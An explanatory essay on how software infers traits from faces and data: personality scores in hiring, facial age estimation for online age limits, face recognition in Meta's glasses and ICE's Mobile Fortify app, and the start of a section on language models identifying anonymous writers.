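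Suppose round-faced men work as well as anyone else, but interviewers find them childish and steer them into worse-paid jobs. The software gives them a low score on some trait, and researchers find that low scores go with low pay. This correlation is real, and it correctly predicts that the next round-faced man will earn less. An employer who mistakes the score for a measure of ability will reject him, just as earlier interviewers did. His lower pay then becomes part of the next set of data, where it makes the score look like a better predictor.

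A similar problem arises if people grow into the personality that others expect. A man may have become timid because everyone treated him as timid. The score would then be right about him, but an employer who rejected him for being timid would be repeating the treatment that made him so.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, make this argument about a bank whose software recommends refusing loans to Black applicants more often than to other applicants. A bank that follows the recommendation acts as if something about the Black applicants makes them less likely to repay. The software may only have learned that the bank used to refuse Black people loans or charge them different rates.

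The MBA data do not settle how much of the pay gap comes from prejudice. Among 1,374 students at several top schools, photo scores correlated only weakly with grades and admission test results. Guenzel and colleagues conclude that the scores add information that tests miss. But prejudice would also produce a score that predicts pay and not test results, because a computer marks a multiple-choice test without any image of the candidate's face. The link between photo scores and time spent in the first job is better evidence for personality, since employees partly choose when to leave. However, employees who are treated badly may also leave sooner.

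In the same records, the pay gap between the top and bottom fifths appears much larger, at 22% for men and about 16% for women. These figures are unreliable because the researchers fitted the weights to only 883 men and 217 women. In groups that small, the method can produce a large gap by chance, and none of the five traits was statistically significant for women. A better test would compare photo scores with ratings of work, such as anonymised reports, by people who haven't seen the worker.

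### Sexual orientation and politics

Similar claims about faces had already caused a public argument. In a study published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford trained software on profile photographs and reported that it could tell gay from heterosexual men with 81% accuracy, and gay from heterosexual women with 71%. They took this as support for the theory that hormones in the womb shape both the face and sexual orientation.

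Critics found simpler explanations. Gay and heterosexual people in the pictures differed in how often they wore glasses, makeup or facial hair. According to Andrews and colleagues, the strongest signal came from head tilt and camera angle. In a 2019 replication with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, John Leuner obtained 68% for men and 77% for women, and still obtained 63% and 72% when the pictures were heavily blurred. So the pattern was real, but much of it did not depend on the detailed shape of the face.

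In 2021 Kosinski reported that software could identify a person's political orientation almost 70% of the time, even after controlling for demographic factors. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do you have a conservative face?* (2022) compares this result to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face. In 2024 Kosinski and two colleagues controlled grooming, posture and expression more carefully, and the correlation between predicted and actual politics was only 0.22. Andrews and colleagues think even this correlation may reflect head tilt. The features that distinguished liberals from conservatives, such as the apparent size of the chin and the visibility of the nostrils, are the ones that change most when someone tips their head forward.

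The EU now bans AI systems that use biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation or political opinions, but the ban does not list personality.

### The charge of pseudoscience

Andrews and colleagues consider the work of Kachur's team a revival of physiognomy. They accept that such software finds real patterns and can apply them to new photographs. But they object that researchers treat successful prediction as evidence of a biological cause without ruling out other causes or showing that the software measures the traits it is supposed to measure. This criticism is fair for the MBA graduates' scores, which nobody has checked against a personality test.

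Other criticisms are weaker. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes an app that assigned the writer a different temperament when he smiled. That is a good reason to distrust that app, but when Guenzel and colleagues tested their own software on neutral and smiling pictures of the same people, the scores varied much less within a person than between people. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, was written by a reader who was impressed.

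Guenzel and colleagues say their paper is not an argument for using photo scores in hiring. They call the method statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because people can hardly change their faces. They are less worried about race and sex, since an employer could adjust the software to select equal shares of each group. That adjustment would not help a white man who lost out to other white men because of his face. They think selecting by face violates his autonomy and gives him less reason to work on his personality, because any improvement may not show in his photograph.

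Their paper also presents it as an advantage that faces are hard to change. Applicants can fake their answers to a questionnaire, and some look up instructions online for passing a well-known hiring test. A face is harder to fake, so the employer gets a more dependable score, but for the same reason an applicant whose face gets an unfavorable score can do little to change it.

### What employers use

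HireVue, an American company that runs video interviews for employers, used to score candidates' faces as well as their words. It claimed that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into traits including personality, according to slides by Guenzel and colleagues. In 2019 a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis because it added little to what the software could learn from candidates' language and was not worth the public concern. The company still used software to score what candidates said.

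It is less clear whether employers score still photographs. The 2026 paper refers to "growing use in industry screening", but the 2025 draft names no employer that scores profile pictures. The draft lists large firms, including Bain and JP Morgan, as users of one personality test, but that test measured behaviour. Companies have sold video tools that read small facial movements for personality and "culture fit", according to the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*. Vendors mostly keep their methods secret.

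An employer could still use the rule even if the inference behind it were unsound. LinkedIn photographs are easy to collect, and employers seldom discover their mistakes because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. A firm that must cut 1,000 applications to 50 may be satisfied with any score that looks objective. Drawing lots would be just as quick, and an applicant rejected by one firm might be chosen by the next. But if many firms bought the same software, they would all reject the same people.

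## Online age checks

Software that guesses age from a photograph is easier to check than software that guesses personality, because researchers can compare every guess with a date of birth. Governments now rely on such guesses to enforce age limits on the internet. Age limits treat people unequally, but most people accept them for alcohol, driving and voting, partly because everyone is too young for the same number of years. Until recently, websites with age limits worked much like the coin-only cigarette machine with a notice on it. They asked visitors for a date of birth, and a twelve-year-old could enter any year.

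### Estimating age from a face, an account or a document

A face check starts with a selfie or a short video. The software finds the face, often tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and estimates the person's age with a network trained much like FaceAge. The service then compares the estimate, such as 21.3 years, with a threshold. For a website, any gap between estimated and actual age is an error rather than a sign of health.

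A face check can estimate someone's age without identifying them. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that face recognition compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person. Age estimation needs only one photograph, which the service can delete afterwards.

A company can estimate users' ages from their behaviour, without a camera. It trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, to find patterns that distinguish younger users from older ones, and then applies the model to everyone else. Meta, for example, has said that it looks at birthday greetings and the ages mentioned in them. The model can revise its estimate as a person keeps using the service, but a new account provides little data.

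In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth. The user then usually takes a selfie, which face recognition compares with the picture on the document, so that a child can't just use a parent's licence. A separate company often does all this and tells the website only whether the user is old enough.

Many services combine these methods. They use behaviour to pick out doubtful accounts, offer those users a face check, and ask for a document if the face check is inconclusive.

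### How far off the face estimates are

By August 2025, NIST had tested 33 age estimation programs on millions of photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office pictures, the best program was wrong by an average of 2.2 years and the worst by 5.9 years.

Part of the error changes from one picture to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. Even the steadiest programs' estimates varied by about two years, although his pose hardly changed. The programs also gave varying ages for one of the researchers in a single minute of video, as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. Another part of the error persists across pictures of the same person. The programs tended to overestimate Kalina's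 age, often by about five years.

NIST reports results by sex and region of birth, which it uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity. It does not measure skin tone, because skin tone is hard to estimate from a photograph and faces also differ in many other ways, such as the shape of the jaw and eyebrows. In 2024, NIST found that errors were almost always larger for female faces.

Some of the differences between groups have since narrowed. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, a program submitted by the American company ROC in February 2026 had an average error of 2.5 years for West African men and 2.9 years for West African women. No other program did better for either group.

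### A buffer of seven years

If a program is as likely to guess too high as too low, a threshold of 18 will let through nearly half of the people who are about to turn 18. Services therefore add a buffer. British shops have long done the same under a policy called Challenge 25, in which cashiers ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18.

The table shows what happens when a service for over-18s accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least 25. It uses NIST's August 2025 results for one program each from the identity companies Idemia and Incode. The figures come from immigration office photographs and give equal weight to men and women from six regions.

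| Actual age | Pass with Idemia's program | Pass with Incode's program |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| 21 | 15% | 25% |
| 22 | 22% | 33% |
| 23 | 32% | 44% |
| 24 | 42% | 54% |

Of 1,000 17-year-olds who each try once, 19 pass Idemia's check and 47 pass Incode's. Of 1,000 adults aged 18 to 24, with equal numbers of each age, about 810 have to prove their age another way with Idemia's check and about 730 with Incode's.

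More accurate software would help these young adults only if the service used that accuracy to lower the threshold. With the threshold at 25, a perfect program would send all of them to a second check, because they are all under 25. Those who pass do so only because the program overestimates their age.

Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 would cut the share of 17-year-olds who pass Idemia's check from 1.9% to 0.7%. But it would also raise the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who need a second check from 14% to 19%. With the threshold at 25, about three quarters of the adults who need a second check are under 25.

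The choice of program matters more than the choice between a threshold of 25 and one of 28. The weakest program in the evaluation let through 52% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. The share of 17-year-olds who passed also rose on webcam pictures from border crossings, to about 4% with Idemia's program and 25% with Incode's. A selfie taken in a bedroom may resemble a border picture more than it resembles a photograph taken in an immigration office, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

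The next table breaks down the results for Idemia's program by sex and region of birth.

| Region of birth | Girls aged 17 who pass | Boys aged 17 who pass | Women aged 24 who need another check | Men aged 24 who need another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 3% | 0% | 56% | 50% |
| West Africa | 7% | 3% | 54% | 62% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.4% | 69% | 60% |
| South Asia | 1.8% | 0.6% | 59% | 52% |
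| South-East Asia | 2% | 0.6% | 57% | 54% |
| Eastern Europe | 3% | 0% | 65% | 55% |

A 17-year-old girl from West Africa is roughly five times as likely to pass as one from East Asia, though the 7% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. At 24, a woman from East Asia is more likely to need a document than one from West Africa. When programs tend to overestimate a group's age, more of its children pass and fewer of its adults need a second check. Of the 33 programs, 30 let through a larger share of girls than of boys aged 14 to 17.

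Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the lowest rate of wrong passes in NIST's test with a threshold of 25 was 1.7%. If that rate is for 17-year-olds, as it appears to be, the best software had barely improved on this measure since August 2025.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from social media. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep them from having accounts. Children and their parents face no penalties, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*, but a platform can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

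An age limit of 16 is harder to check than one of 18. Many 16-year-olds have no driving licence, so a platform that adds a buffer of several years to the limit may leave them with no easy way to prove their age. This gives platforms a reason to rely on behaviour, which lets them look for children without asking every user to prove their age.

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15. By the end of March, platforms had removed over 310,000 more, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* reports. Meta alone barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according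 to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% about three months after it began, a drop of about a fifth. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5% of the 803 children aged 10 to 15 in the second survey had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Some of that use was legal, because the law bans accounts and a child can watch a YouTube video without one.

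The two sets of figures are compatible because one child may have had several accounts, including some he no longer used, and may have opened a new one when a platform closed the others. The regulator also found that a substantial proportion of under-16s had kept their accounts or passed the platforms' age checks (eSafety, 2026).

JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026) describes the regulator's complaint, among others, that platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. If every attempt at Idemia's check gave a 17-year-old boy a fresh 1.9% chance of passing, as NIST's results suggest for a single attempt, ten attempts would give him a 17% chance. The real increase is probably smaller, because a boy who looks young will look young in most of his pictures. But a platform that allows unlimited attempts loses much of the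 protection its buffer provides.

The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and planned to decide on enforcement by mid-2026. The investigations were still going on in December, according to Smalley (2026) in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*. By then, dozens of other countries had introduced similar bans or were working on them.

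### The UK's Online Safety Act

The British law first regulated content rather than accounts. Since 25 July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks, and platforms must keep children away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimates, photo identification, credit cards, and checks through a bank or mobile phone company, but not a box that says "I am over 18". It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

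A trade body for age-check companies reported about five million extra checks a day soon after the rules took effect. Many people avoided the checks by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, where the site may not ask for an age. Ofcom reported that the number of people using VPN apps each day more than doubled to a peak of over 1.4 million in August 2025, then fell to about 900,000 by November. These totals combine children evading the checks with adults who didn't want to show their face or passport to a pornography site.

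Ofcom also reported that visits to pornography sites from the UK fell by almost a third in the first three months. Part of that fall must be due to people switching to VPNs, which make their visits seem to come from outside the UK. The checks probably also kept out some children, especially younger ones who would have come across a site by accident and had no plan for getting past a check.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

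OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model uses account and behavioural signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that these signals include the times of day the user is active, the age of the account and the age the user gave at sign-up. If the model classifies the user as a minor, ChatGPT blocks content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and depictions of self-harm.

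An adult whom the model misclassifies as a teenager can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the picture within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Adults can also verify their age in advance, and OpenAI then stops running predictions on their accounts.

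The system soon made mistakes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that a similar system at YouTube had wrongly restricted "countless" adults. These complaints don't give an error rate, but even a low rate would affect many people, as with sensors for drunk drivers. If a company wrongly flagged 1% of 500 million adult users, it would put 5 million adults in the teenage version.

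Most people whose accounts OpenAI restricts by mistake would suffer less than a 16-year-old in Australia whose account a platform closes by mistake, because they can still use ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore reasonably restrict an account on weaker evidence than a platform needs before it deletes one.

### Protecting children, and what it costs adults

Supporters of age checks point to the harm to children. The Australian law aims to protect young people's mental health, and OpenAI introduced its system after several teenagers became dangerously dependent on chatbots and some of them died. A check can be worthwhile even if some children get past it. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government compares its ban to the minimum drinking age. Few people would abolish the drinking age just because some teenagers still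 drink.

The comparison has limits, because a cashier looks at a customer's face and forgets it, while a website may keep a record. Alcohol laws also don't usually stop teenagers from talking to one another or reading about politics. Reddit has challenged the Australian ban in the country's highest court, where the government's lawyer defended it as a modest and justified curb on political expression. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, and held that it burdens adults' speech only incidentally.

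The number of closed accounts doesn't measure whether children are better off. eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, which should provide better evidence, though other things in their lives will change during that time.

The strongest objection is that identity documents collected for age checks can be stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers had gained access to a contractor's systems and might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent in the documents to appeal a decision about their age, so the age check had put them at risk of identity theft.

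Face estimates avoid much of this risk if the service really deletes the pictures, but people whose estimated age falls within the buffer still have to show documents. A 19-year-old who has no passport or driving licence, or who doesn't trust the website with one, may lose access to something she has a legal right to see. A service can reduce the harm by offering several kinds of second check and by using an outside company that passes on only a yes or no.

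### Using the estimates for other purposes

An age estimate can be used in many decision rules besides "if the user is under 18, refuse". Hanaoka and colleagues list possible uses for the software, including advertisements that change with the viewer's age, statistics about cinema audiences, and age assessments of asylum seekers. The list is not evidence that anyone has used an estimator from an online age check in these ways.

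In July 2025 the British government announced plans to introduce facial age estimation during 2026 for asylum seekers who say they are children and whose age officials doubt. The method is the same as in an online check, but the consequences of an error are very different. A young adult who fails an online check can show a passport, while many asylum seekers have no documents. If the software overestimates a child's age, the child may have to live among adult strangers. NIST's results for girls from East and West Africa are a good reason for caution, particularly if officials use an ordinary webcam.

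Google and other advertising companies were estimating users' ages from their browsing long before any law required them to identify children. A company can also use the same age prediction both to protect teenagers and to offer adults a new product. OpenAI announced its age prediction system after saying it would give adults some content that it had previously blocked for everyone.

Companies have misused other data collected for safety. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty in the United States for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that users had provided to secure their accounts. The case did not involve age estimates, but it shows that stating a purpose for collecting data doesn't by itself stop a company from using the data for another.

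The Australian law is meant to prevent this. A platform that collects personal information for an age check must destroy it afterwards, and generally can't use it for anything else without consent. These rules cover the selfie but not the software that analyzed it. A vendor could sell the same software to an employer who wants to reject older applicants, or to a carmaker that wants its cars to spare younger people. Both examples are speculative, but neither buyer would have to build an age classifier from scratch.

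## Face recognition in smart glasses and police phones

Unlike software that only estimates a person's age, face recognition identifies the person, and a name can lead to records of facts that no camera can see, such as a debt, a criminal conviction or a deportation order. A shop could then follow the rule "if the customer has a conviction for theft, refuse" without asking the customer anything. Banks and border guards have long been able to apply rules like this because people have to show them identification. Face recognition makes it possible to apply such rules to anyone who walks past a camera.

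### How a face becomes a name

Face recognition software first finds the face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of the nose. To identify someone, the software compares the new faceprint with a gallery, a stored set of faceprints linked to names.

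A common way to compare two faceprints is to treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If the software has scaled every arrow to a length of 1, it only has to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. Two photographs of the same person almost never give identical lists, because the light, the angle and the face itself change. The software therefore reports a match whenever the similarity is above a chosen threshold. As in other classifiers, raising the threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones.

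### Why larger galleries cause more false matches

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner makes one comparison. Software that identifies a stranger compares the stranger with every face in the gallery, and each comparison is another opportunity for a false match. Let *f* be the chance that the software matches two different people, and *N* the number of faces in the gallery. If the person is not in the gallery and the comparisons are independent of one another, then:

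expected number of false matches = *N* × *f*

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The table assumes that *f* is one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,200,000,000 | 1,200 | almost 100% |

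The last row roughly corresponds to the size of the databases that US immigration officers can search from their phones. According to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), these contain more than 1.2 billion face images. The real false match rate may be far lower than one in a million, and many of the images must show the same people. But reducing the chance of a false match to 1% in a gallery that large would require a rate of about one in 120 billion.

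Many systems show only the closest match, so nobody has to read through 1,200 names. That doesn't protect a person who isn't in the gallery from being misidentified, because the closest match is then somebody else. A larger gallery also contains more lookalikes, so an officer comparing the two pictures by eye is more likely to accept a wrong match.

### Strangers on the Boston subway

In 2024, two Harvard students used Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses and PimEyes, a face search engine, to identify strangers on the Boston subway. A video of the experiment went viral (MacRumors, 2026). The students also searched public databases and found people's workplaces, relatives and home addresses, according to *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026). They approached several people and confirmed the information in conversation, without revealing how they had got it.

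A viral video can't show how often the method fails, because its makers choose which encounters to include. But the students used only glasses that anyone could buy for around $250 and search tools that anyone could use online.

Before such tools existed, a stranger on a train had what lawyers call practical obscurity, meaning that facts about him were available in principle but took too much time and money to gather. His address might have been in a public database for years, but another passenger couldn't look it up without knowing his name. The students made it quick and cheap to get from his face to facts that were already available.

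Meta responded that the glasses have a small white light that signals when they are recording. Horne (2026) notes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that some owners have physically disabled it. A working light warns a passenger that someone is filming him, but he has no way of knowing that the wearer is also looking up his address. Collins reports that Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025.

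### The dormant code in Meta's app

The students had to combine their tools themselves, but by early 2026 Meta was putting most of a face recognition system into Meta AI, the phone app that goes with its glasses. Meta called the feature NameTag internally. WIRED revealed this on 4 June 2026 in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. By then, people had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and Meta had been telling the public that it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

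On the same day, a security researcher published an independent inspection of the Android version, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026). It describes three neural networks on the phone. One finds faces, one crops and straightens them, and one turns each face into 2,048 numbers. The app also had a database for names and faceprints, and a notification for successful matches.

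Buchodi started the process by hand with a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. When the gallery was empty, the app found no match and saved the cropped face and its faceprint in a folder called "NameTagsPending". Buchodi then added one faceprint to the gallery and ran the test again, and the phone displayed "Recognized Michel Foucault".

The inspection could not show that the system was working for ordinary users. On a normal account, the feature did not appear in the app, and the screen the notification was supposed to open did not exist. Buchodi also never saw Meta send names or faceprints to the phone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, to confirm that the code was there, and described it as "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". "Active" is stronger than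 the evidence supports, because Buchodi had to start the process by hand and static analysis cannot show whether a program runs in normal use.

The most important unknown is whose faces Meta would have put in the gallery. Horne reports that a May version of the app called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met". With a gallery of 300 acquaintances, the glasses would make very few false matches and could not identify strangers. If Meta filled the gallery with people from its social networks, the glasses could do to millions of passers-by what the students did on the subway. Buchodi found that the database was part of a system for synchronising data between devices, so Meta could probably have filled it remotely.

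Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features, and said that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made". The feature had not shipped, but its code was on customers' phones. The company added that it was not building a central face database. Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, went further and said that "the feature does not exist".

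Meta removed nearly all of the code in an app update on 5 June, the day after the report. WIRED examined the new version and found that the recognition software, the notification and the folder for unrecognised faces were gone. A few fragments remained, including a menu label and a dead link. EFF also reported the removal, but warned that it did not mean Meta had permanently changed its mind. Meta did not explain the removal or rule out bringing the feature back, which it could do just as quickly with another update. The company had shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021 but remained interested in the technology.

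On 29 October 2026, Democratic US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an investigation into allegations that Meta's glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent and that Meta uses the images to train its AI, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, reports that the senators' letter called the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They gave Meta until 25 November to answer.

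### Glasses for blind people

Glasses that recognise faces could greatly help blind people, who often can't tell who has come into a room until the person speaks. They could also help sighted people who can't recognise faces, and the many more who forget the names of people they have met. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes an internal document in which Meta planned to release the feature at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public.

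The needs of blind users are a strong argument for a small gallery of stored faces. A blind man needs to know that his sister or a colleague is standing in front of him, and both could agree to let him store their faces. He gains much less from learning the name and address of every passenger on a train, which sighted people don't know either. Glasses that recognized only acquaintances who had agreed would give him most of the benefit and be of little use to a stalker.

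The same planning documents give reason to doubt that helping blind people was Meta's main purpose. One memo suggested launching during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other things. Meta would not tell WIRED whether the tool was for blind or low-vision users.

### Immigration officers who act on a match

US immigration officers already use face recognition on people in the street. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 20 May 2025, according to the *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. CBP's systems compare the data with government records and return possible matches and biographical information.

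Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) lists what an officer may see after scanning a person's face, including the person's nationality, possible citizenship status, possible visa overstay, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. The officer can therefore apply the rule "if this person has a deportation order, arrest" to someone who carries no papers and refuses to speak. An officer needs at least a name and date of birth to use SAVE, the citizenship-checking system, but only a face to use Mobile Fortify.

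404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that people cannot refuse the scan and that the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, whether or not the person is a citizen. The data may also affect people later in unrelated situations. Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026) describes court records from Maine that show how ICE's data can feed into CBP's screening of travellers.

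The department says officers in the field work with limited information and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. It says the app speeds up identification and helps protect victims. A quick scan can also benefit the person scanned. In Chicago, agents stopped a man named Gutiérrez who had no identification with him. They photographed his face, and he recalls them admitting that he "does got papers", according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. Without the app, they might have held him for longer. But they had no good reason to stop him, and officers may be more willing to stop people if they can clear them in seconds.

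The weight officers give a match matters more than how fast they get it. The department's inventory refers to "possible matches". But Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes that ICE officials told Congressman Bennie Thompson that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship such as a birth certificate. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) points out that this conflicts with the department's most recent known policy, which did not allow enforcement based solely on face recognition.

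At least one documented error shows why the old policy made sense. In 2025, officers in Oregon scanned the face of a woman they had detained in a raid, and the app returned two different wrong names. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes the incident, which became public through a CBP official's testimony. One case does not give an error rate, but this mistake was unusually easy to notice because the two names contradicted each other. If the app had returned a single wrong name, the woman would have had to prove it wrong, perhaps to an officer who didn't have to look at her birth certificate.

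Officers used the app throughout a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but the number that depended on a face match is unknown. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that the technology affects racial groups unequally. Even perfectly accurate software could have that effect. The inventory lists no demographic variables for Mobile Fortify, but an officer sees a person's skin colour before deciding whether to scan their face.

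### Oversight of the app

ICE began using the app before finishing its checks. The department's 2025 inventory lists testing, the impact assessment, the appeal process and several other safeguards as "in-progress". In January 2026, FedScoop reported that government rules required agencies to stop using such high-impact tools by April if the tools still lacked the minimum safeguards.

DHS did not publish an updated inventory until July. By then it had generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had been happening in the meantime with tools that had no published safeguards. A completed form also doesn't show how often a tool is wrong.

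No court has yet settled whether officers may rely on the app, but a case in Oregon limits what they can do with a match there. In February 2026, a federal judge barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in the state unless the officer first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

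The order adds a condition that Mobile Fortify was not built to check. A match can give an officer a name and an immigration status, but neither establishes that the person will run away. ICE did have a related tool, the "Hurricane Score," which rated from one to five how likely immigrants living in the community were to abscond while their cases were pending. FedScoop reports that ICE had retired it by July 2026. If officers got a similar score on their phones, they might treat it as the individual finding that the judge requires, even though it would be a guess based on how other people had behaved.

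In June 2026, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* reported that ICE wanted to give thousands of local police officers access to its face recognition technology.

### Leads and evidence in police work

Police have good reason to want face recognition when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. Without it, detectives may have to show the picture around and hope someone recognises the face, and witnesses make mistakes too. A search can suggest a name in seconds, and the detective can then check where that person was at the time of the crime.

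The check is essential because the suspect may not be in the gallery. Suppose police search for 1,000 suspects, of whom 400 are not in the gallery, and the software always returns the closest face. At least 400 of the names will be wrong, however good the software is. Most of these errors will only waste some of the detectives' time if they check each name, but innocent people may go to jail if they don't.

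A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false face recognition match by police in North Dakota. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports that she accuses the police in her complaint of treating the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence.

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Alain Vizcay Osorio had been arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective or to grant the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

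The ruling does not decide whether the detective did what Osorio accuses him of. If he did, a written rule was not enough to protect Osorio. According to the complaint, the detective's department already allowed officers to use face recognition only as a source of leads.

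## Language models that put names to anonymous writing

Face recognition needs a picture, and people who write online under a made-up name usually don't post one. But they do mention their city, their job, or the illness they want advice about. A patient reader could always have combined these clues to identify the writer, but it took hours and few writers were worth the trouble. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work for a few dollars. An employer could therefore apply rules based on things that applicants revealed only in writing they thought was anonymous.

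### Why a few facts are enough

Suppose one American in 300 lives in a certain city, one in 2,000 is a veterinary nurse and one in 100 keeps bees. If these facts are independent, one American in 60 million fits all three, or about six people in the country. One more detail, such as the year the writer moved to the city, would probably identify her.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, applied this reasoning to records that hospitals and states had released without names. She estimated from 1990 census totals that 87% of Americans probably shared their combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth with no one else. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and got 63%.

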